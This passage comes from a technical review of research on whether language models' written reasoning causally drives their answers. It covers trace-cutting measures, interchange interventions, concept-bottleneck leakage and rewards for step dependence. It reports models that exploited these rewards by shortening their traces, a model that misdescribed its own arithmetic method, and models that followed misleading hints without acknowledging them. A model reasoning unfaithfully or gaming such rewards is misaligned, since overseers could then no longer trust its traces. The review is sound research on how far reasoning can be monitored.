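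To test whether the tasks needed written reasoning, the researchers trained the same model to answer without it. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than the one trained to answer directly. Reasoning didn't improve the outcome on these tasks, so an outcome reward can't be expected to preserve it. On tasks where either measure was higher, the model trained to reason was 18 points more accurate.

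On the hardest problems in MATH, however, outcome-only training raised causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. The traces also became longer and more detailed. The declines elsewhere are therefore not a general effect of outcome rewards, and harder problems may favour reasoning that the model relies on.

Causal importance and sufficiency after outcome training also depend on the reasoning the model starts with. Across the 40 tasks, higher starting values tended to go with higher final ones, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and had the model imitate worked reasoning from o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, before outcome training. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 and sufficiency at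 about 0.65. Without any, they ended at 0.05 and less than 0.1.

Accuracy also rose from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The model had apparently been stuck with poor reasoning that outcome rewards alone did little to improve. Once it could write useful steps, the same rewards made it more likely to use them. Yu and colleagues also tried to target dependence directly by adding their two measures to the reward.

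### Judging which steps matter

Causal importance gives one score for a whole trace, but a person checking a solution wants to know which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text of a solution shows which steps those are.

They used repeated completion, making 50 attempts from the end of every step. A step's importance is its advantage, which here means how much the step changes the share of attempts that reach the original final answer, whether or not that answer was right. They called a step consequential if a statistical test gave at least a 95% probability that it had changed the share by more than 10 percentage points.

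Most of the solutions were to maths problems, from school exercises to competition questions. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with long reasoning mode turned off, only 1.8% of the steps in the test problems were consequential. Similar sentences could have very different effects. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. It then found a wrong sign, and the chance of reaching its final answer rose from 52% to 94%.

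Du and colleagues asked other language models to read the text and rate how important each step was. They also trained some of these models, which they call critics, on the measured importance values. The score in the table is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if consequential steps rank near the top. The ceiling is below 1 because 50 completions give a noisy measure of importance.

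| | Solutions with wrong answers | Solutions with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Trained critics | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |

Without training, even the best judge scored only a ninth of the ceiling overall. Training helped mainly on solutions with wrong answers. Of the 0.5% of steps the critics ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in solutions with wrong answers, compared with 8% to 16% in solutions with right answers.

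Part of this difference may arise because the consequential step in solutions with wrong answers was often the one that stated the final answer, which is easy to recognise. When the answer was right, the critics had to find the step where the model worked out how to solve the problem, and they mostly couldn't.

This is a problem for anyone using a judge's step scores to explain an answer, because the scores may correctly mark every step as valid without showing which steps led the model to its conclusion. However, a step that Du and colleagues classify as unimportant may be essential.

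Suppose a policy writes 81 after 96 in 95% of its attempts at the pen problem. It always reaches 54 after writing 81 and never reaches it otherwise. The chance of reaching 54 is then 0.95 before the step and 1 after it, so the advantage of writing 81 is only 0.05. Du and colleagues prove that a step's advantage over its alternatives is

advantage over alternatives = A / (1 − π)

where A is the ordinary advantage and π is the probability that the policy takes the step. Here this gives 0.05 / 0.05 = 1, the largest possible value. The step is necessary, but it falls below the threshold for a consequential one because the policy could be relied on to take it. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a logically necessary step can have no advantage, and say that their measure is most informative when the outcome is uncertain.

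The same point weakens one of their other conclusions. Turning on the long reasoning mode raised the share of solutions that were likely to succeed from the first step onward from 24% to 61%. They infer that many of these problems were effectively solved before the response began. But they estimate success by letting the model finish its remaining reasoning, so a high starting value shows that the model reliably solves the problem, not that it could answer without reasoning.

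Their experiment with misleading hints is more convincing. They gave the model 100 stories in which most readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the responses had at least one consequential step. When they added a hint that an expert thought the narrator was not in the wrong, the share fell to 15%, and the model gave the expert's answer 95% of the time. The hint had usually determined the answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

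### Steps that a model uses but doesn't need

Cutting a trace also forces a model to answer before it has finished reasoning, which the models that Yu and colleagues studied didn't do in training. The interruption itself may change the answer, which would make the reasoning seem more important than it is. The model might also switch to a shortcut that it wouldn't otherwise use, which would make the reasoning seem less important than it is. The comparison with direct answering avoids this problem, but it shows only whether another model could learn the task without reasoning.

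Editing a trace has similar problems. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared artificial edits with resampling, where the model writes several continuations and the researchers select one with the content they want. In decision-making tasks, edits had small and unstable effects compared with resampling. So when a model barely responds to edited text, as the driving models did, this may be partly because the text is unlike anything it would have written.

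Deleting a step may also have no effect because the model writes it again. For example, if someone removes 81 from a pen solution, the model may restore it in the next line as "81 ÷ 3 = 27". Macar and colleagues therefore resample until the content no longer reappears, then measure the effect on the answer. They define a step's resilience as the number of attempts this takes.

Even a perfect test of whether a model needs a step wouldn't show whether the model uses it. For example, three policies might always write 96, 81 and 27 and then answer 54. The first already has the answer and ignores the steps. The second could find the answer without the steps, but when they are present it doubles the last number. The third can't solve the problem without writing the steps.

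| Policy | Answer if cut after 96 | Answer if 27 becomes 28 | Answer if resampled after 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its steps | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Uses its steps but doesn't need them | 54 | 56 | 54 |
| Needs its steps | Wrong | 56 | 54 |

Cutting the trace identifies only the policy that needs its steps, while changing a number identifies both policies that use them. Resampling doesn't distinguish between the three policies, because each one reliably completes the solution. Low causal importance therefore shows that the model could have reached its answer without most of the text, but the model may still have read the answer from that text.

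Redundant steps seem to be common. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports that self-checking mostly confirms an answer the model has already reached. Yet training on traces that contain such checks can improve the model's first attempt, so a step can be useful in training even if it rarely changes the answer to a particular question.

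Changing a number can also give a misleading result when the model uses the written steps but corrects errors in them. A policy that corrects "81 ÷ 3 = 28" will answer 54, and so will a policy that ignores the line. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as the network's activations.

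## Whether the network's internals match the imposed parts

A network's activations are the numbers its layers compute while it processes an input. Researchers use them to look for an intermediate structure in two ways. They can train a probe, a small model that predicts a variable such as "pens left" from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but only an intervention tests whether the network uses it. In an intervention, researchers replace some activations and check whether the output changes as it should if the network has the assumed structure.

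### Reading a variable and changing it

Suppose a policy answers the pen problem without writing any working. Researchers could run it on thousands of similar problems and train a probe on its activations to predict the number of pens left. Even if the probe is correct every time, later layers may not use that number. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) describe this as the basic limitation of probes in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. A powerful probe might also calculate 81 itself from activations that contain only 96 and 15, so researchers usually prefer simple linear probes.

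An interchange intervention directly tests how the network uses the activations. The researchers run the network on a second problem in which someone removes 12 pens instead of 15, which leaves 84. They copy the activations that supposedly hold "pens left" from this run into the run on the original problem. If the network uses them as intended, it should output 84 ÷ 3 × 2 = 56. If it still outputs 54, it doesn't rely on those activations for the number of pens left.

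Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network to show that correct answers don't guarantee a matching structure. Its two inputs are each 0 for false or 1 for true, and it should output true only if both are true. The network computes

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and outputs true if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. This gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. In the assumed structure, h₁ represents the first input and h₂ the second.

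Suppose we take h₁ from the input (1, 0) and put it into a run on (0, 1). If the structure were right, the network would act as though both inputs were true. But the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs false. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%.

The swaps have to work for anyone to predict what the network will do after a person corrects one of its internal variables. This is true even if no real input produces h₁ = 0.45 together with h₂ = 0.5, in which case these failures never affect an actual answer. Edited reasoning traces raise a similar concern when they contain text the model wouldn't have written.

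### Readable values in hidden reasoning

Probes and interventions can give conflicting results about the same network. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) reports such a conflict in a small model that reasons in hidden vectors instead of words. The training method, CODI, teaches one network to solve problems either by writing out every intermediate value or by producing six hidden vectors and then the answer. Training pushes the hidden-vector mode's activations just before the answer towards those from the written mode.

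The task is to multiply by each new input, add 1, and keep the remainder after dividing by 50:

s₁ = x₁, and then sₜ = sₜ₋₁xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

With three inputs, the model has to compute s₂ on the way to the answer s₃. A probe could read s₂ with near certainty at all six vectors. The researchers then changed x₂, which made the model answer wrongly, and copied in activations from the original run at one position at a time. Copying them in at the marker before the first vector restored up to 100% of the answers. Copying them in at the first vector restored about 80%, and at the second about 70%, but copying them in at any later vector restored none.

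Some of the later vectors may still be useful, because copying one of them leaves the wrong value in the others. In another test, Liang and Pan let the answer position read from only one hidden vector at a time. Any of the first four was enough to keep most of the accuracy. The third and fourth vectors therefore hold a usable copy of s₂, although correcting either one alone doesn't fix the answer. Only the fifth and sixth failed both tests.

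On problems with 4 to 31 multiplications, the hidden reasoning no longer followed the written steps the model had learned from. The researchers could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate values. They attribute this to multiplications that erase earlier information. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders modulo 50. About 59% of the possible inputs erase some information, so the model can often predict the answer from the last few inputs and a rough summary of the earlier ones.

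With a prime modulus such as 41, no multiplication erases information. In that case, accuracy fell sharply, and even the last intermediate value became unreadable. The experiments used three-layer networks trained on worked examples, so they don't show how reinforcement learning would affect a larger model's hidden reasoning.

### Modules that don't do their named jobs

Designers can also build the intended structure into the network itself. A neural module network turns a question into a program and runs a separate small network for each operation. To count the black dogs in a picture, it might run

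count(filter[black](find[dogs]))

The find module should mark every dog, the filter module should keep the black ones, and the count module should count them. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether trained modules did these jobs. One test used NLVR2, a set of sentences to judge true or false against pairs of photographs. The researchers supplied the correct programs and asked experts to mark what each module should select in 536 examples.

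An F1 score measures the match and is high only if a module selects most of the right objects and few wrong ones. The table compares versions of the network.

| Version | Answer accuracy | Match with intended outputs (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counter that adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Restricted learned counter | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Restricted counter and extra supervision | 69.6% | 0.36 |
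| Restricted counter, extra supervision and isolated words | 68.7% | 0.47 |
| Highest possible match | – | 0.89 |

The most accurate version had by far the worst match. Its counter received the image features, so it could do the work of the earlier modules. In one example, it correctly counted three objects although the find module's output was mostly meaningless. The restricted counter has fewer than 300 parameters and receives only the earlier modules' probabilities and information about overlapping objects. Its count therefore depends on those modules, so they get more useful feedback during training.

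The extra supervision consisted of labels for the find and filter modules on a different set of images. Another shortcut can arise in a phrase like "red car", where the network's representation of "car" can also contain "red". The find module may then select only red cars and leave nothing for the filter module to remove. Isolating the words prevents this by hiding the other words from each module.

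Subramanian and colleagues found a similar benefit for questions about written passages. Supervising the modules that find numbers and dates reduced the mismatch with the intended outputs from 11.2 to 6.5, and the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Modules that received no direct supervision improved too. Removing a module that could answer straight from the passage also reduced the mismatch, from 9.5 to 6.9, but lowered the answer score by 2.7 points.

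A better match helped with new questions only in some cases. On the photographs, the modules with the best match did not generalise better. On the passages, the researchers trained a model on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested it on minimums and "less than". The model scored 78.3 with module supervision and 32.3 without it.

These experiments all used supervised learning. They didn't test a component reward for each module's output, which might help in the same way. Even the best version was far from the highest possible match. Berlot-Attwell (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic VQA*, a review of such systems, points out that the remedies require designers either to limit what each module can learn or to provide more annotations. Another approach is to program most of the operations by hand. Those operations then do exactly what their names suggest, but the system can't learn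 new ones.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck uses named variables instead of named modules. One network computes variables such as "wing colour" or "pens each" from the input, and a second network makes its decision from those variables alone. A person should be able to read the reasons for a decision and correct any wrong value.

This works only if the variables carry no other information. Suppose the second network receives only "pens each" and has to predict the price of one share, where pens cost 2 or 3 equally often. It can be right at most half the time if it receives the true value, 27. But the first network could send 27.2 when a pen costs 2 and 27.3 when it costs 3. Both round to 27, so the variable looks correct, and the second network can now answer perfectly. This hidden information is called leakage. The English messages between translation networks drifted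 in a similar way, except that their visible wording changed.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best achievable from the true values. In the pen example, that is 50 percentage points. The paper also warns that human corrections can lower the accuracy of a leaky model. If the first network sends 26.3 and a person corrects it to 27, the correction removes the leaked price.

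A high score for the named variables is therefore not enough to show that each contains only its concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an illustration in which the variable "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male". *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that ordinary training encourages each variable to contain its concept but doesn't discourage it from containing more. Rounding the variables before the second network receives them limits this leakage. In the pen example, it would also return accuracy to 50%.

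*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares leakage in four designs. One measure is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than the true concept does. This averaged 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.108 for the leakiest design, a probabilistic one. Another design, ECBM, scored 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Low leakage is therefore not evidence that a decision depends on the named concepts. The comparison used one training run per design.

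Replacing the predicted values with the true ones tests for leakage more directly. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) did this at every step of a task with agents trained by reinforcement learning. If the agents had relied heavily on hidden information in the variables, their reward should have fallen sharply. It fell only slightly, which suggests any leakage was small. Some of the drop could also have come from the agents having adapted to the usual errors in their estimates.

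### A bottleneck that exposed a shortcut in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents for Atari games that avoid most of this problem. An extractor first lists the objects on the screen and their properties. Fixed functions then calculate relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small network learns to choose actions from these values by reinforcement learning, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree whose rules a person can follow. The game reward never trains the extractor or the fixed functions, so training can't cause them to encode extra information in the named values.

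Across nine games, the agents did about as well as ordinary deep networks or better. In Pong, the decision tree showed that the agent placed its paddle according to the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This works because the opponent follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions are more than 99% correlated. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, both this agent and the ordinary networks did no better than random play.

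Saliency maps for the ordinary networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. The decision tree was more informative because it showed which relation the agent used. Removing the opponent from the list of objects fixed the fault, and the retrained agent could play with or without a visible opponent.

Removing a single named relation is less reliable. When Delfosse and colleagues removed all the calculated relations, the decision trees did worse in six of the nine games, but the neural networks did worse in only one, because they could recalculate the relations from object positions. If a designer deletes "distance to opponent" but leaves both positions in the input, a neural network can still use that distance. The researchers also made the task easier for the agents by reading the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory. Most agents coped with added errors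 in these readings, but a task without clear objects would need different variables.

Interventions can also show that a bottleneck matters without showing what its variables mean. In *Prism* (2026), an agent that plays the board game Go assigns each position to one of 64 concepts. When the researchers replaced its moves under one concept with random legal moves, its win rate against a standard program fell from 100% to 51.8%. The agent assigned that concept to 15.4% of positions, and good moves in those positions were evidently important, but random moves there would lower the win rate by a similar amount whatever the concept represented.

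### When reward alone teaches the task's state

An agent without imposed structure might still learn the right variables because it needs them to earn reward. Allchin (2026) tested this in *When Does Reward Teach State?* using hidden automata, which are machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read symbols. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, and the rest are random. It sees every symbol but never the state, and it receives a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepted state.

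In the parity task, for example, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the agent succeeds if the total number of 1s is even. An agent that keeps track of the count can guarantee success when it controls the last symbol, and otherwise succeeds half the time. Its best possible success rate is therefore 75%. Random play succeeds 50% of the time, which is 0.67 of the best rate. Allchin reports rewards on this relative scale and measures state recovery as

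(probe accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. Allchin also trained the same kind of network with the true states as labels. This network learned to track the states almost perfectly, so a lack of capacity does not explain a failure under reinforcement learning.

The main test used 153 randomly generated automata. In the table, the state counts as missing if average recovery was below 0.5, and reward counts as high if it was at least 85% of the best possible.

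| Type of automaton | Number | State missing | State present, lower reward | State present, high reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

In a permutation automaton, no symbol sends two different states to the same next state, so the agent can't forget the past. Parity and arithmetic with a prime modulus both have this property, and hidden reasoning failed on both. Allchin suggests that credit assignment is the cause of these failures. In parity, a single random symbol later in the sequence makes the two outcomes equally likely, so the final reward provides little information about an early choice. The mathematical argument assumes a policy that doesn't react to later symbols, and Allchin presents it only as a possible explanation.

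Most agents that failed to learn the state also earned little reward, and only two of the 106 reached 0.85. Agents reached that level on 28 automata, and the state was readable for 26 of them. In these tasks, high reward was therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the state was present. The tasks have few shortcuts, unlike a maths problem whose answer may already be in the training data.

Low reward was less informative because agents could fail for different reasons. On a task that required sequences to end in 1000, the agent represented the state but chose poor actions. The probe was 62 percentage points more accurate than the baseline, but the agent earned only 41% of the best reward.

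Allchin tested whether policies used a state that could be read from their activations. On a similar task, editing the activations to indicate a different state changed the agent's action as predicted in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the training run. Edits of the same size in a random direction did so in 4% to 7%. In two of the five runs, the targeted edits worked no better than random ones, even though probes could read the state in this task.

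On a counter with five states, Allchin gave the agent an extra symbol that identified the current state 10% of the time and was otherwise noise. The symbol alone raised reward to 0.90 and the probe's advantage over the baseline to 38 percentage points, compared with 14 when the symbol was always noise. Adding an auxiliary loss that trained the network to predict the symbol raised reward to 0.93 and the probe's advantage to 47 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the information in the symbol, but the loss also raised reward on the longest test sequences from 0.61 to 0.80.

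Potential-based shaping had a similar effect. With the ideal potential (the best achievable success rate from each state), the probe's advantage reached 30 points on parity and 35 on a three-state counter. Training the network to predict the true state directly gave advantages of 28 and 36 points. Shaping can therefore affect what a network learns to represent even when it leaves the best policy unchanged.

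Interventions also gave clearer results for policies trained with auxiliary losses. In the seven policies Allchin tested, editing the state produced the predicted action in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits. The synthetic automata had at most 11 states, and the main networks had only about 63,000 parameters. A preliminary version of the experiment with language models found no case of high reward without a readable state.

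### Adding one way and describing another

A network can also calculate an answer differently from the way its written steps describe. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum, while another works out that its last digit is 5. Together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model said it had used the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

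Other language models also use unfamiliar methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. Their interventions provide evidence that the helix plays a causal role in both addition and subtraction.

A reward for writing "96 − 15 = 81" doesn't favour the school method over any other that gives 81. Whether using a different method counts as a mismatch depends on the level of detail. A network could subtract by rotating a helix and still pass 96, 81 and 27 from one stage to the next, as the written solution describes. A person who wants to correct the number of pens left needs only this coarser match. Any explanation in the text of how the model carried a digit needs separate evidence.

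### Training the internals to match

Geiger and colleagues offer a more direct remedy, called interchange intervention training. The designer writes the intended structure as a causal model, which specifies the variables and how each depends on the others. The designer also decides which activations should represent each variable. During training, a program performs the same swap in the causal model and the network, then adjusts the network until the outputs agree:

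loss = Σ difference(causal model's output after swap, network's output after swap)

The loss is summed over pairs of inputs. If it is zero for every possible pair, the network is guaranteed to match the causal model at the chosen level of detail. For the small true-or-false network, one update raised interchange intervention accuracy from 81.25% to 100% without changing any of the network's ordinary answers.

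This is stricter than an auxiliary loss that makes a variable readable, and it also penalises leakage. Suppose the activations for "pens each" also contain the price, and a swap brings in 28 from a problem where pens cost 3. The causal model combines 28 with the original price of 2 and gets 56. A network that uses the swapped-in price of 3 gets 84, so training pushes it to take the price from the original question instead.

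Geiger and colleagues tested the method on images, navigation commands and logical relations between sentences. In the image task, the network sees four handwritten digits, and the first determines which of the other three to report. The causal model specifies this rule but not how to recognise handwriting, which the network still has to learn. In all three tasks, networks trained with the method generalised better and matched the causal model more closely than networks trained on extra labels or extra examples derived from that model.

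The main drawback is that the designer must know the causal model in advance. Results can also depend on which activations are chosen, according to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025). The zero-loss guarantee is also hard to obtain, because large networks rarely match the causal model perfectly and researchers can test only a sample of the possible swaps.

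The three tests used labelled examples, although Geiger and colleagues say the loss can be combined with other training objectives. For the pen problem, a designer could easily calculate the right answer after every swap, but the method would also train the network away from equally correct solutions, such as pricing all 81 pens before dividing them. For a task like writing a research report, the designer has no training target, because nobody can calculate exactly how the final text should change when one intermediate finding replaces another.

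## Rewarding dependence on the steps directly

Some researchers reward a model for depending on its steps without first writing a causal model, which interchange intervention training requires. They change the model's written steps or the question, check how this affects the answer, and base the reward on the result. Unlike a reward for correct steps, these rewards depend on the link between the steps and the answer. But a policy may also find unintended ways to pass the test.

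### Adding causal importance or sufficiency to the reward

Yu and colleagues, who defined causal importance and sufficiency, also used each measure as a reward:

reward = outcome reward + α × sufficiency

reward = outcome reward + β × causal importance

Cutting a trace after every token would be too slow during training, so they cut each one at ten evenly spaced points and averaged the results. Measuring sufficiency takes two calls to GPT-4o-mini per rollout, so they sampled four rollouts per problem instead of eight to save money. With four rollouts, one pass through a task's 20,000 training problems takes 160,000 calls.

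Weights of 1.0 gave the best balance. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed close to that of outcome-only training. Three more runs with a weight of 0.8 on causal importance also ended with similar accuracy, although the outcome-only model learned faster at first. The sufficiency result comes from a single run because the calls were expensive.

Neither reward reliably helped with tasks that the model could hardly do at the start. The researchers attribute this to the rewards containing no extra information about the task. The formulas support this explanation, because the added terms don't depend on whether the answer is right. Suppose one rollout of the pen problem answers 54 after a plan too vague to follow, so it gets 1 for the answer and 0 for sufficiency. Rollout C, whose steps are mistaken but easy to follow, gets 0 for the answer and 1 for sufficiency,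 which gives it the same total. If every rollout fails, the added term can still rank them, but only by how easy they are to follow.

Imitating a few expert traces before reinforcement learning does provide information about the task. In the earlier experiment with traces from o3-mini, the model imitated only the reasoning, not the final answers. Just two or eight examples raised causal importance to between 0.18 and 0.28 and sufficiency to about 0.45 to 0.5. Larger sets also raised accuracy, unlike the added rewards. However, someone has to supply good traces. The rewards don't require any, but they can only reinforce reasoning that the model already produces some of the time.

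A trace can look sufficient just because it repeats the question. If it restates that there are 12 boxes of 8 pens, the reader can solve the problem from that sentence alone, and its two answers will match. Yu and colleagues tested for this with a stricter measure, SR−, which deletes paraphrases of the question from the trace before the reader sees it. The models trained with the added rewards still improved on SR−, so repetition doesn't account for the whole gain.

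Other shortcuts remain possible. The program removes the final answer only where it appears in exactly the same form, so it would leave "fifty-four" in place when the answer is "54". As written, the formula also gives a score of 1 if the reader finds no answer either time.

A policy can raise causal importance by committing to an answer later. In the earlier example, where the chance of answering 54 rose gradually over three lines, the average divergence was 0.23. If the policy instead writes two lines of general remarks and puts all the arithmetic in the third, the chances become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The average rises to 0.35, although the answer depends on the same arithmetic. A policy could also have the answer internally from the start and learn not to give it when interrupted. SR− doesn't rule out either form of delay, because it tests only what a reader can recover.

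### Scrambling the steps

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, argue that cutting a trace confuses two effects, because it removes information as well as breaking the chain of reasoning. Their method keeps every line and changes only the order. It scores a response by

F = ℓ(original trace) − average ℓ(scrambled traces)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the response's final answer, given the question and the trace. Suppose 54 is a single token with a probability of 0.9 after the original trace, and 0.6 and 0.3 after two scrambled versions. Then F is ln 0.9 − (ln 0.6 + ln 0.3)/2 ≈ 0.75.

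The program makes two scrambled versions of each trace and skips traces with fewer than four lines. The method takes fairly little compute because it needs only three probability calculations per response and generates no new text.

Only correct responses receive the added reward. Within each group, the program ranks the correct responses by F and spaces their added rewards evenly from −0.3 to +0.3. Three correct responses would earn 0.7, 1 and 1.3, plus a small reward for format. Every correct response still earns more than every wrong one, and the policy can learn even from a group in which all the answers are correct. However, the added rewards of the highest- and lowest-ranked correct responses always differ by 0.6, even if their F scores are almost identical.

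With a weight of 1.0, F scores improved on outcome rewards only when they were ranked. Ranked scores led to an average accuracy of 39.8% on unseen tasks, compared with 38.0% from outcome rewards alone and 34.5% from raw F scores. Lowering the weight to 0.3 raised the accuracy with ranked scores to 41.3%.

The score has two weaknesses as a measure of dependence. First, a frozen copy of the starting model calculates the probabilities, so F measures how much the order of the lines affects that model's predictions. The policy in training may use its own text differently.

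The other is that order can matter for reasons unrelated to good reasoning. The line "27 × 2 = 54" still gives the answer wherever it appears. Instructions such as "take 15 off that" and "double the result" depend far more on their order but are harder for a person to check. A policy could raise F by making each line less complete, though the experiments did not test for this.

### How models exploited the rewards

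Yu, Chen and colleagues compared CRoS with four other added rewards on Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters: causal importance, sufficiency, Early Answering and Adding Mistakes. Early Answering cuts the trace at five points and rewards the share of cuts that change the answer. Adding Mistakes inserts an error at each of five points, lets the model continue from each error, and rewards the share of errors that change the answer. All five rewards applied only to correct responses.

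The models trained on two kinds of puzzle. The table gives their accuracy on five other kinds, followed by the results of a test with misleading hints. The last column shows how often a model that switched to the hinted answer acknowledged the hint in its trace.

| Added reward | Accuracy on unseen tasks | Average trace length in tokens | Followed the hint | Acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
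| Before training | 37.0% | 1,331 | 10.6% | 20.2% |
| None (outcome only) | 41.8% | 1,890 | 13.9% | 18.8% |
| Early Answering | 34.2% | 350 | 15.4% | 4.8% |
| Causal importance | 34.2% | 316 | 19.1% | 10.7% |
| Adding Mistakes | 43.0% | 754 | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| Sufficiency | 43.8% | – | 10.6% | 13.3% |
| CRoS | 46.8% | 1,762 | 21.8% | 34.0% |

Rewards based on cutting the trace made it much shorter and less useful. Another language model judged 31% of the steps informative after training with causal importance and 52% after outcome-only training. Only 30% of the traces explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 74% for CRoS.

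The researchers suggest that a model with little information in its trace has to guess, so its answer is more likely to change after a cut. This explains the Early Answering result better than the causal importance result, because if a trace adds no information, the probability of the answer stays the same at every cut and causal importance is zero. A more likely reason for the causal importance result is that any text written once the answer is already likely, such as a check, lowers the average, so the policy benefits from leaving it out.

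These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that rewarding causal importance preserved accuracy, because that finding concerned the tasks the models had trained on. On those tasks, accuracy here fell only slightly, from 34.5% to 32.5%. The harm on unseen tasks also depended on the training data. When Yu, Chen and colleagues trained on only one of the two puzzles, the causal-importance reward raised accuracy on unseen tasks from 39.2% to 43.4%.

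The Adding Mistakes reward made models more fragile. It is highest when an inserted error changes the answer, so a model loses reward if it corrects the error. The share of traces with signs of self-correction, such as "wait" or "actually", fell from 18% under outcome rewards to 12% under Adding Mistakes. On a number puzzle, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%. Greater sensitivity to edits can therefore mean that a model has become worse at handling mistakes.

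CRoS avoided these problems, but its advantage is smaller than it appears in the table. The accuracy figures there come from 500 problems in total. On a larger set of 2,500, CRoS scored 44.9% and outcome-only training scored 43.6%. With a 12-billion-parameter model, the scores were 58.4% and 56.4%.

To support the claim that CRoS is less sensitive to changes in content, the researchers inserted a sentence giving away the answer at different points in a trace. The CRoS score varied from 0.07 to 0.12, while Adding Mistakes varied from 0.36 to 0.54. But CRoS is a difference in log-probabilities and Adding Mistakes is a share of changed answers, so the widths of these ranges aren't comparable. Relative to its lowest value, CRoS varied more than Adding Mistakes.

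None of the rewards used the hint test, which makes the rise in acknowledgement under CRoS more convincing. Counting only traces that named the source of the hint gave 26.0% for CRoS and 13.3% for outcome-only training. However, the CRoS model also followed misleading hints more often. Multiplying the averages in the table suggests that it followed a hint without acknowledging it in about 14% of cases, compared with 11% after outcome-only training and 8% before training. Someone reading its traces would therefore learn about more of the hints it used, but also miss more of them.

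The CRoS model was also less likely to decline questions that have no answer. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its reasoning may produce an answer in that reasoning and repeat it in the final response, even when it should have declined.

### Dropping one step

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) proposes a simpler reward called Contrastive Step Reinforcement. During training, a program removes a random step from the trace, then rewards the model if the answer changes and penalises it if the answer stays the same. Each example needs two extra passes through the model, one with a step missing and one with the steps shuffled.

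They tested it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using each of 200 grade-school maths problems once. The average reward was −0.14, compared with −0.34 for training on correctness alone, and training took 4.8 hours instead of 1.5. Basu and Chakraborty call this result preliminary, and it is hard to interpret. If the average includes the reward for changed answers, the two numbers measure different things. If it measures only task performance, as they say when describing the results, the higher average doesn't show that the model came to depend on its steps.

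Another number in the paper suggests that it didn't. A second version of the method tracks the quantity

V = average KL(answer probabilities with all steps, answer probabilities with one step missing)

KL divergence is zero if removing the step leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it grows the more they change. During training, V remained at 0.0000035, so removing a step barely changed the probabilities. The paper's claimed safety guarantee for this version is that training must keep V above −0.05, a limit every model meets because KL divergence can't be negative.

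The reward also penalizes policies whose steps are redundant. A policy that restores a missing 27 from the earlier lines still answers 54, so it gets a penalty even though it used those lines. Basu and Chakraborty found an extreme case when they tested large commercial and open models. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of grade-school problems with written steps and 2% without them. But removing a single step changed its answer only about 1% of the time, so the reward would treat those steps as unused.

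A policy could get a higher reward by writing no redundant steps and never repairing a gap. Adding Mistakes produced the same fragility, but nobody has tested whether Contrastive Step Reinforcement does.

### Unlearning a step

A model can often repair or replace missing text, so Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, change its weights instead. Suppose a model has written 96 and is about to write "96 − 15 = 81". The researchers first ask it for an immediate answer. They then make five small updates to a copy of its weights so that it becomes less likely to write that line. With the text unchanged, they measure how far the model's confidence in its immediate answer has moved:

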